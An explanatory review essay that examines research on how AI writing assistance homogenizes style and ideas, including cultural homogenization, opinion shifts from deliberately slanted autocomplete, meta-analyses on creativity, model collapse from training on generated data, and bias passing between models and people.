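If AI makes texts more alike, it matters which texts they come to resemble. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had always lived in their country. Each wrote four short texts in English, three about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and one an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Participants were randomly assigned to write alone or with GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words whenever the writer paused.

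| | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Share of the final text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |
| Tasks in which the writer modified a suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |

According to the abstract, the suggestions made Americans more efficient than Indians. But the suggestions saved Indians 35% of their time and Americans 30%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract's claim depends on another measure, writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. If two people write equally fast and one accepts four suggestions while the other accepts two, the first scores half as much. Indians accepted more suggestions, so they would tend to score lower even if each suggestion had helped them just as much.

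Agarwal and colleagues also argue that Indians had to do more work to make the suggestions fit, citing the last row of the table. But the difference is only 4 points, and resampling the tasks typically changed each group's figure by that much, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence for an unequal benefit is therefore weak.

The evidence that the texts became more alike is better. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI suggestions to 0.54 with them. Texts from the same country also became more alike, but by less. The researchers then compared texts written with AI in one country to texts written without it in the other. AI moved Indians' texts toward the Americans' usual style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' texts toward the Indians' by 0.12. Both effects are small. The tests also treated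 thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although the texts came from only 118 people, so the results are less certain than the paper's statistics suggest.

The researchers also trained a classifier to tell Indian from American texts. It was right 90.6% of the time on texts written without AI and 83.5% on texts written with it. For the emails, which mention no food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, barely better than the 55% it would have scored by always guessing "Indian". Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the AI's suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

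Some of the changes were in content. One Indian who wrote about the festival of Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi. A text written with AI mentioned lights, sweets, gifts and "happiness and warmth", though it also included some local detail, such as fireworks and oil lamps. Writers who described the rice dish biryani without AI named a regional style and its side dishes, while those with AI tended to use words like "rich" and "aromatic".

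The suggestions had less effect on what people chose to write about. The model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but about 13% of the Indian writers chose it with or without AI. Three essays written with AI named sushi as a favorite food, and no essays written without it did. Indian public figures were the subject of 54% of the texts written without AI and 44% of those written with it, but in groups of 24 and 36 this difference could be due to chance. Most people seem to have kept their own choice of topic but accepted the model's wording.

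### When the suggestions take a side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat, Naaman and colleagues tested whether an AI assistant's suggestions change what people believe. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. Independent judges found that the assistant had influenced the opinions in the posts. In a survey afterward, the writers' own opinions had also shifted.

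In two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found that biased autocomplete suggestions shifted participants' attitudes on societal issues (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased.

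Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that biased suggestions shifted opinions by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even in people who did not accept the suggested text. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments, and that warning people before or after they wrote did not prevent it. The researchers attribute the shift to people partly writing the biased view themselves, since expressing an opinion can lead someone to adopt it. But this can't fully explain the shift in people who rejected the suggestions. For them, reading an argument while thinking about the topic may have been enough.

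These experiments show that an assistant can shift opinions when researchers give it a slant, but ordinary assistants may lean less consistently. The researchers also surveyed people right after the task, when the arguments were fresh. A shift in the average opinion doesn't by itself make people more alike. If everyone moves half a point in the same direction, the differences between them stay the same. Opinions become more uniform only if the people furthest from the model's position move the most, or if people on both sides move toward a position in between.

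### The average effect across studies

The experiments above each used between about a hundred and a few thousand people, and only a few kinds of tasks. The meta-analysis *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people who used AI with people who didn't. Work done with AI was more alike, and the researchers found no sign that this was due to journals preferring striking results. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a shorter version of the analysis, gives the effect size as d = 0.334, about a third of a standard deviation.

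If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen similarity score from work done with AI would be higher than one from work done without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger effect. It estimated that AI reduces the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, or 73% on the same measure. But that estimate rests on only four studies, one of them Doshi and Hauser's. Another seems to have compared people's stories with stories that models wrote alone, which would exaggerate the effect of using AI as an assistant. The newer, smaller figure is more reliable. Holzner and colleagues also found that people who worked with AI produced more creative work than people without it, by 0.27 standard deviations, so the gain for individuals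 isn't limited to Doshi and Hauser's short stories.

The effect also depends on the task. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that it was strongest when people had to solve a specific problem, such as improving public transportation, and weaker in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. De Rooij and Biskjaer found no clear differences among open tasks, writing and visual art. When a problem has fewer good solutions, people may rely more on what the model suggests first. The researchers compare this to fixation, a psychological effect in which seeing an example makes it harder to think of anything else.

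They argue that a small effect can matter because so many people use the same few models. But more users don't make any two texts more alike. If 5% of people who ask for help with a city's buses propose the same app, that share stays the same whether a hundred people ask or a million. More places adopt the same proposal as the number of users grows, but the number of rare proposals grows too. The harm from scale therefore depends on whether anyone finds and uses the rare ones.

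Most of the 19 studies involved text, so the result may not hold for music or other media. A few studies in the meta-analysis compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and showed a small decline in variety. Those studies lack random assignment, so they have the same weakness as the larger studies of published writing.

### Writing style before and after ChatGPT

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 880,000 published texts. Most are stories posted on Reddit, articles from the local news site Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers, written from 2018 on. The journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

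The researchers gave each text a score for the complexity of its writing and calculated the variance of the scores for each month. A low variance means that people write at a similar level of complexity, even if they write about different things. To test whether ChatGPT's release changed the variance, they fitted a line with a possible break:

variance = starting level + trend × time + jump at release + change in trend × time since release

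| Texts | Trend before the release | At the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts | Falling | No clear jump | Fell faster |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear jump | Began to fall |
| Patch articles | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Began to fall |

All three kinds of text became less varied after the release, but only the Patch articles show the sudden drop that the paper describes in its discussion. The decline in abstracts had begun years earlier.

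Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helped predict the variance in later ones. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for Patch. The evidence linking the break to AI is therefore weakest for Patch, where the break was sharpest. For Reddit, the test used the previous 20 months, but the data end 24 months after ChatGPT's release, so hardly any of the months tested followed a full 20 months of ChatGPT use.

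Another problem is the measure of AI use. The detector, Binoculars, classifies a text as AI-written if a language model can easily predict it. It makes few mistakes in benchmark tests. But if people began to write more predictably for reasons unrelated to AI, the detector might flag more of their texts and their writing could also become less varied, which would make AI look responsible. Changes in who posts or what they write about could also affect the trends. For example, if computer scientists increasingly write about the same few topics, their abstracts may become more alike even without AI.

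### What rewriting changes

A second part of the study avoids these problems because the researchers used AI to produce the rewrites themselves. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rephrase them or correct their grammar. The table shows how the variance of writing complexity changed.

| Model and instruction | Abstracts | Reddit stories |
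|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro, correct grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, correct grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, correct grammar | +23% | −24% |

The paper's abstract reports a fall in variance of 21% to 50%. Variance is a squared measure, so the typical distance from the average shrinks by about 11% to 29%. The exception, Llama 3's corrections of abstracts, shows that the result depends on the model and the instruction. The experiment is good evidence that rewriting itself can narrow style, but it doesn't show how much published writing has changed, because real users can reject edits or ask for a different tone.

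The researchers then tested whether rewriting hides who wrote a text. They trained classifiers to predict traits that writers had reported about themselves, such as age group or personality, and applied the classifiers to the texts before and after rewriting. The scores combine the share of a group's members that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns someone to that group. A perfect score is 1. The last column shows how much of the classifier's advantage over random guessing disappeared after rewriting.

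| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

After rewriting, the classifiers' errors also skewed toward judging authors to be older, male, Democratic and less empathetic, so rewriting may make many people sound like one kind of person.

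However, the researchers trained the classifiers only on the original texts. A classifier that has never seen rewritten text may do badly on it because the style is unfamiliar, even if the clues remain in another form. Agarwal and colleagues trained a new classifier on the texts written with AI, so their result is better evidence that the clues themselves became weaker.

Sourati and colleagues also checked known links between people's traits and the words they use. They report that rewriting erased several of these links, but some of the changes are very small. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064, which is statistically significant, to 0.055, which is not. The link between gender and words for negative emotions weakened more clearly, from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations.

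Losing personal clues when AI rewrites a text can help or harm the writer. A psychologist may miss signs of depression in someone's rewritten messages. An applicant whose dialect would lead a model to rate them lower may benefit from the rewriting, but they have to give up their own way of writing to get equal treatment.

### Favored words in news and speech

Rewriting can also spread particular words. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for such words in news articles. For each language, he gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its endings with the real ones. Each word received the score

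score = log(share of the model's endings that contain the word ÷ share of the real endings that contain it)

A positive score means the model uses the word more often than journalists do. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the real ones, which gives a score of 5.75. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. Juzek suggests that models learn such preferences mainly from English text or from the judgments of English-speaking raters, then carry them into other languages.

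He then counted how often the 20 words the model overused most in each language appeared in real news. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, their frequency rose by 15.1% on average. The frequency of comparison words, which the model and journalists used equally often, fell by 4.5%. The overused words rose by 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German, but they became less common in eight languages, including Persian (down 33.2%) and Japanese (down 29.9%). Extending the list to the top 50 words reduced the average rise to 9.9%.

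Juzek does not conclude that AI caused the rise. The collection doesn't record which sites its sentences came from, and the mix of sites may have changed. The pandemic may also have mattered, because it dominated the news in 2020 and 2021 and left less room for words like "captivated", which is on the English list. But Juzek also tracked several groups of words in ten languages from 2012 on. Their use rose slowly before ChatGPT and faster afterward, so AI may have sped up an existing trend.

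Even if AI is responsible, the counts don't show whether journalists picked up new words or published text that a model had written. Unscripted conversation is more informative because people can't paste a chatbot's words into it. Juzek cites two studies, by Yakura and colleagues (2024) and by Anderson, Galpin and Juzek himself (2025), that found words favored by AI becoming more common in spoken English, including unscripted speech. This suggests people absorb some of the vocabulary. They may get it from chatbots directly, from articles written with AI or from one another.

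Some words can also become more common without reducing variety. If a rare word becomes more common, a language's everyday vocabulary may even grow. Juzek cites a 2025 study of English news by Fitterer and colleagues that found more of the vocabulary typical of AI but no clear evidence that articles had become more alike. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI suggestions raised the variety of words within each Indian writer's text to the American level, although the texts as a group became more alike.

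### How use and incentives change the effect

*A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that how similar AI makes people's writing depends on whether they accept a model's output as it is or question, select and recombine it. Doshi and Hauser's results give this only limited support. Writers who could choose from several AI-generated ideas wrote better stories than writers given only one, but their stories were almost as similar to one another, perhaps because the ideas were themselves alike.

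Incentives may have a larger effect. The blog Prism Agenda (Jason Lee, 2026) describes a randomized experiment by Nathaniel Jo and Manish Raghavan of MIT, who paid some participants for quality alone and others for writing something different from everyone else. The second group's texts were more varied. These participants didn't use AI less, but they copied less of its text and used it more to develop ideas and edit. Most experiments on AI and creativity don't reward participants for being different from one another. Novelists and advertising agencies do benefit from being different, so the experiments may overstate the loss of variety in such work. They may be more accurate for routine reports and emails, where writers have little reason to stand out.

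People also react against writing that sounds like AI. Juzek cites research from 2024 in which the best-known signs of AI text became less common after they drew public attention. But he cites a 2025 study in which other words that models favor kept spreading. People can avoid only the habits they recognize, so someone who deletes "delve" from a draft may leave its structure and argument as the model wrote them.

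Models also differ in which words they overuse. Juzek compared these words across several models and found a correlation of 0.85 between GPT and Anthropic's Haiku, but only 0.46 between GPT and Google's Gemini. If people use a range of models, their vocabulary should converge less than if everyone uses ChatGPT. Their ideas may still become less varied, since models from different companies often produce the same first idea.

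AI can also bring new ideas into a culture. *AI isn't coming for your job, it's coming for your mind* (2026), an article from the investment company Baillie Gifford, presents this argument by Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution. In 2016 and 2017, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's best players of the board game Go with strategies that people had not found in centuries of play. Players studied these strategies and made better decisions as a result.

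The example shows that a machine can widen what people know. But in Go, winning shows that a strange move is good, so a program can discover such moves by playing many games. Writing has no such test for a strange metaphor, and preference training tends to reward familiar ones. The argument is more convincing for fields in which people can check whether a new idea works, such as drug discovery, than for fiction or political debate.

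### From a change of style to a loss of ideas

The trials and the studies of published text mostly measure different things. Doshi and Hauser's experiment concerns ideas as well as wording, since the writers received plots, but it covered only one short story. The trends in published text span years, but they concern sentence complexity and word frequency. Two reporters who both overuse "emphasize" can still investigate different scandals, and a hundred students could propose the same solution to a housing shortage in different styles.

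In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett describes a March 2026 opinion paper in which psychologists and computer scientists at the University of Southern California, where Sourati works, argue that AI is standardizing how people think as well as how they write, and that this could reduce humanity's collective wisdom. The rewriting experiments can't support the claim about thinking, because the models were supposed to leave the content alone. By the researchers' own measure, they mostly did, with 87% of the rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original. But such scores can miss important changes, because a sentence and its negation can score nearly as high.

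Early evidence suggests the effect may last. A few studies in de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis gave people new creative tasks after they had stopped using AI, and their ideas were still more alike than other people's. The researchers call this preliminary. Lee also describes a 2026 study in *Technology in Society* that combined an analysis of 419,344 academic papers with a seven-day experiment. When participants lost access to AI, their creativity scores fell sharply, but their work continued to become more alike for months. It is hard to attribute this to the experiment alone, because participants could have kept using chatbots in daily life.

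A stronger test would give one group an assistant for several months and a comparison group none, then have both work without AI on problems they hadn't seen before. Raters who didn't know which group wrote each answer would count the different ideas, so that similar wording wasn't mistaken for similar ideas. They would also need to count ideas that neither group had at the start, because an assistant could remove some old ideas and add new ones. If the first group still produced a narrower range of ideas a year after giving up the assistant, they would have lost variety in their ideas and not only in their style.

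## Models and people that learn from model output

The web contains texts that people wrote with AI, as well as texts and images that models produced alone. Developers collect this material to train later models, and people see it too. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by OpenAI's chief executive that ChatGPT produces about a thousandth as many words each day as all of humanity. If one model's outputs are skewed or lack variety, later models and the people who write later texts may learn from them.

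### How rare views disappear by chance

If 1% of texts express a certain view and a developer trains a model on a random sample of 100 texts, the probability that none of them expresses the view is 0.99^100, or about 37%. When that happens, a second model trained only on the first model's output can't learn the view either.

If the view survives, its share may rise or fall in the next sample, but for a view this rare, only a fall to zero is permanent. When each model writes 100 texts for the next, the view has disappeared in about 53% of cases after two rounds and about 84% after ten. A larger sample protects rare views only down to a certain share. With 1,000 texts, a view held by 1% is almost certain to survive the first round, but a view held by 0.1% again has a 37% chance of disappearing.

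Chance alone doesn't favor the majority on average. If many developers repeated the experiment, the view would eventually take over in one case out of a hundred and disappear in the rest, so its average share would stay at 1%. Low temperature and preference training, however, push toward the most likely answers in every round.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of rare content when models learn repeatedly from model output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves for a simple case that the process must end with a single repeated item, even if every model copies its data perfectly. Real models also add errors, because they may be too simple for the data or training may not find the best fit. The researchers distinguish early collapse, in which a model begins to lose rare content, from late collapse, in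 which its output barely resembles the original data.

To test language models, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue passages from the articles, trained the next version on these continuations, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

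Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity on similar articles from 115 to 34. Versions trained only on generated text did worse, but versions also trained on a random 10% of the original data in each round did only slightly worse. Without real data, later versions produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some that the first model would never have produced. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

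Along with chance, beam search contributed to this narrowing. The researchers used it to generate the text. It looks for the most probable continuation, so it leaves out rare wording however much text the model writes.

### Replacing data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of handling the data. In one, each model's output replaced all earlier data. In the other, it joined the original data and the output of all earlier models. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When new data replaced old data, the models predicted real test stories worse in every round. When data accumulated, their predictions stayed as good or improved. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests the effect of keeping the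 original data and not of keeping human writing.)

Accumulated datasets are also larger, which could explain the difference. The researchers therefore gave some models equally large datasets of purely generated stories. These models still got worse, but more slowly.

A simple mathematical model shows why. Suppose a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, and each batch of data adds an independent random error. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds a full error, and after n rounds the expected squared error is n times that of the first model. If data accumulate, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total, so it moves the model by 1/n of its own error. This adds 1/n² to the squared error:

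relative squared error = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If the developer discards all earlier data but generates n times as much in round n, the terms are 1/n instead, and the sum grows slowly without limit.

| Data used in each round | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, same amount | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest output only, growing amount | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
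| Original data and all output so far | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Training on synthetic data can still do harm when the error has an upper limit. In the last row, the error ends up more than 60% above the first model's. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulating synthetic data produces a worse final model than training on real data alone.

Average error can also hide the loss of rare content. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained another type of model on photographs of celebrities' faces. With accumulated data, its pictures still showed both men and women, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses and accessories. Keeping the original photographs keeps glasses in the data, but the model may still not learn to draw them.

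### Which condition is closer to practice?

Accumulation is closer to what developers do. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that developers don't delete existing internet data after training a model. Meta trained the first version of Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. Schaeffer worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent assessment of the experiments, but their description of what developers do is hard to dispute.

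In practice, developers train on only part of the accumulated data. Experiments suggest that error levels off in this case too, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof. Selection also brings back the problems with filters. If a quality filter scores polished model output higher than informal human writing, it may keep the original texts out of training even though they still exist.

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped growing. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the model had become worse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had a limit.

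Schaeffer and colleagues expect that models will lose some rare content, but that errors won't grow without limit. In the simple case of repeated sampling, they calculate that the number of rounds before only one item remains is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy. For a dataset the size of the web, that means trillions of models. But rare views, including those of small groups, can disappear long before then.

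### Political slant over ten rounds

Wang and colleagues argue that bias amplification, a shift in one direction, is a separate process from model collapse, in which content is lost and errors grow. In the experiment described at the start, GPT-2 was trained repeatedly on its own news articles, and the share of right-leaning articles grew until the sixth round. The share of center-leaning articles stayed at about 35%, so almost all of the increase was matched by a drop in left-leaning articles.

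The articles also became less coherent. One began as a left-leaning NBC piece about Donald Trump's immigration policy. The first round changed "undocumented" immigrants to "illegal" immigrants, and the fourth called Trump "a man of action". By the tenth, most of the text was "the president" repeated. A classifier still assigns such text a political label, but the label no longer means much.

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to train for 25 passes over the data instead of 5, so that each model copied its data more closely. This slowed the shift only at first and made the text worse. The other two, keeping a random 10% of the real articles in each round and accumulating all the data, worked much better. Both kept the text readable, and right-leaning articles made up about 42% of the output in the tenth round, compared with 54% in the first version and a third of the original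 data.

The argument that amplification and collapse are separate processes relies partly on a second experiment, which started with only center-leaning articles. Keeping 10% of the real articles prevented the text from degrading, but the share of center-leaning output rose from 73% to 88%. The researchers call this amplification without collapse. But the output never became more skewed than the original data, which was 100% center-leaning, so the model may simply have been learning those articles better.

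The researchers also looked for neurons (internal units) whose weights changed along with slant or text quality across 66 versions of the model. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 tracked slant, 1,033 tracked quality and 389 tracked both. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 364, so the result fits the claim that slant and quality have separate mechanisms. But the test's threshold would flag about 460 neurons even if none mattered. When the researchers used the neurons' activity instead of their weights, only 2 tracked quality, far fewer than 460, so the test may not be reliable.

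A simulation gives better support for part of the claim. The researchers repeatedly fitted a curve to 100,000 random draws, enough to make losses by chance negligible. The curve drifted toward the first model's bias when they weighted each draw by the probability the previous model gave it, but stayed where it was when they didn't. This weighting squares the probabilities, as a temperature of 0.5 does. Bias can therefore grow without losses by chance. However, the weighted curve also became narrower in each round, so the simulation doesn't separate bias from loss of variety.

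Wang and colleagues chose GPT-2, which is old and very small by current standards, because they had to train many versions, and they only fine-tuned it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how fast a slant would grow in a current model.

### From picture to caption and back

A skew can also arise when one model's output becomes another's input. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (Dogan, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the model LLaVA described photographs of people and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew new pictures from the descriptions. The researchers designed the process as a loop, but further passes changed little in small tests, so the main results come from a single pass per photograph.

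Among photographs of happy faces from the RAF-DB dataset, women's share rose from 59% to 92%. The share of people aged 40 or over fell from 25% to 8%, and the share who appeared Asian fell from 16% to under 1%.

These changes probably occurred mainly because the prompts were underspecified, not because errors built up. The prompts were descriptions written by LLaVA, which the researchers had asked to focus on the person's emotion and ignore other aspects. The descriptions rarely mentioned gender, age or ethnicity, so Stable Diffusion filled in its defaults. The person's gender in a new picture matched that in the original photograph hardly more often than chance would predict. Most of the shift might not have occurred if the descriptions had included gender.

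The defaults didn't always follow stereotypes. In a second dataset, PHASE, women's share in sports pictures rose from about 9% to 20%, although people tend to associate sports with men. In the RAF-DB pictures, women replaced men among the angry faces.

The results have two weaknesses. Some of the difference may come from labeling, because the figures for the photographs use the datasets' own labels, while LLaVA labeled the new pictures. The new pictures also lost some of the emotion. LLaVA recognized happiness in 84% of the original happy faces, but in only 53% of the corresponding new pictures.

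### Several models instead of one

If models make different mistakes, training them on one another's output might slow the loss. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 copies of a small model, either OPT-125M or GPT-2. They divided the same Wikipedia text among the copies in each group. After each round, they pooled the group's output, shuffled it and divided it again, for ten rounds.

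A single model did best at first because it had learned from all the text, but its predictions of real Wikipedia text soon became much worse. The sixteen models started badly and then improved. Over all ten rounds, the group of four had the lowest average perplexity. With a larger version of OPT, the group of sixteen did best. Adding 10% real text in each round helped the single model most and narrowed the differences between groups, but the number of models that worked best still grew with the number of rounds.

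Part of the benefit may come from training each model on a smaller amount of bad data. With sixteen models, each trains on only a sixteenth of the generated text. The researchers accept that this contributes, but their follow-up tests suggest that it doesn't explain the full benefit.

Perplexity on Wikipedia text also doesn't show whether rare views survive. The copies differed only because each learned from a random portion of the same text, so none represented a particular community or set of opinions. Commercial models that learn from mostly the same web pages may not differ enough to correct one another.

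The number of models may also matter less than where their data comes from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that learn from one another. If a model has no stable source of data, its errors spread to every model that learns from it, directly or through others. But a model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if that data comes from a model with stable sources. Adding more models wouldn't help if they all depended on an unstable one.

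### People who learn from a biased system

People can pick up a model's bias too. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 participants each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, with each set shown for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants chose "sad" 53% of the time.

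The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgments. It classified 65% of new sets as "sad", partly because the judgments were noisy. When the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of them "sad", it classified every set as "sad". When the labels were accurate except for a 3-point shift toward "sad", it reproduced that shift without enlarging it. Like the photo-labeling systems described earlier, it favored the more common answer when it couldn't distinguish the right one.

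Another 50 people did the task alone, then did it with the network. With the network, they gave an answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. They answered "sad" 50% of the time when they worked alone. With the network, their first answers were "sad" 56% of the time on average and 61% in the final block. Because they gave those first answers before seeing the network's, they had learned the bias and weren't merely copying individual answers.

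To compare this with human influence, the researchers replaced the network with people who had studied the first group's answers. They chose "sad" 55% of the time and didn't significantly enlarge the original bias. Two more groups received false information about where the answers came from. Each group in the table had 50 participants.

| Actual source of answers | What participants were told | Average rise in "sad" answers | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
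|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| AI | Another person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

The AI's answers gave participants a stronger bias to learn, and people were about twice as likely to change their own answers when they thought they were disagreeing with an AI. The people in the comparison were less biased than the AI, so the experiment doesn't show that AI would influence people more than an equally biased person would.

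Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, where white men made up 85% of the pictures of financial managers. The 100 participants chose which of six people, one from each combination of two genders and three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. Among those who then saw a series of the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, the share of choices that went to white men rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it went from 28% to 27%. No group saw ordinary photographs of financial managers, so the experiment can't show whether generated pictures influence people more than photographs from a stock-photo site or a business magazine do.

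Glickman and Sharot tested how bias passes from people to AI and back to people. They didn't test a second round by training a new network on the answers of people who had learned the bias, so the "snowball effect" they describe is a prediction. They also didn't test how long the effects last.

People can also learn to be more accurate from an algorithm. In a third task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points shifted their estimates by about 2 points. An accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. By the researchers' measures, the two algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more.
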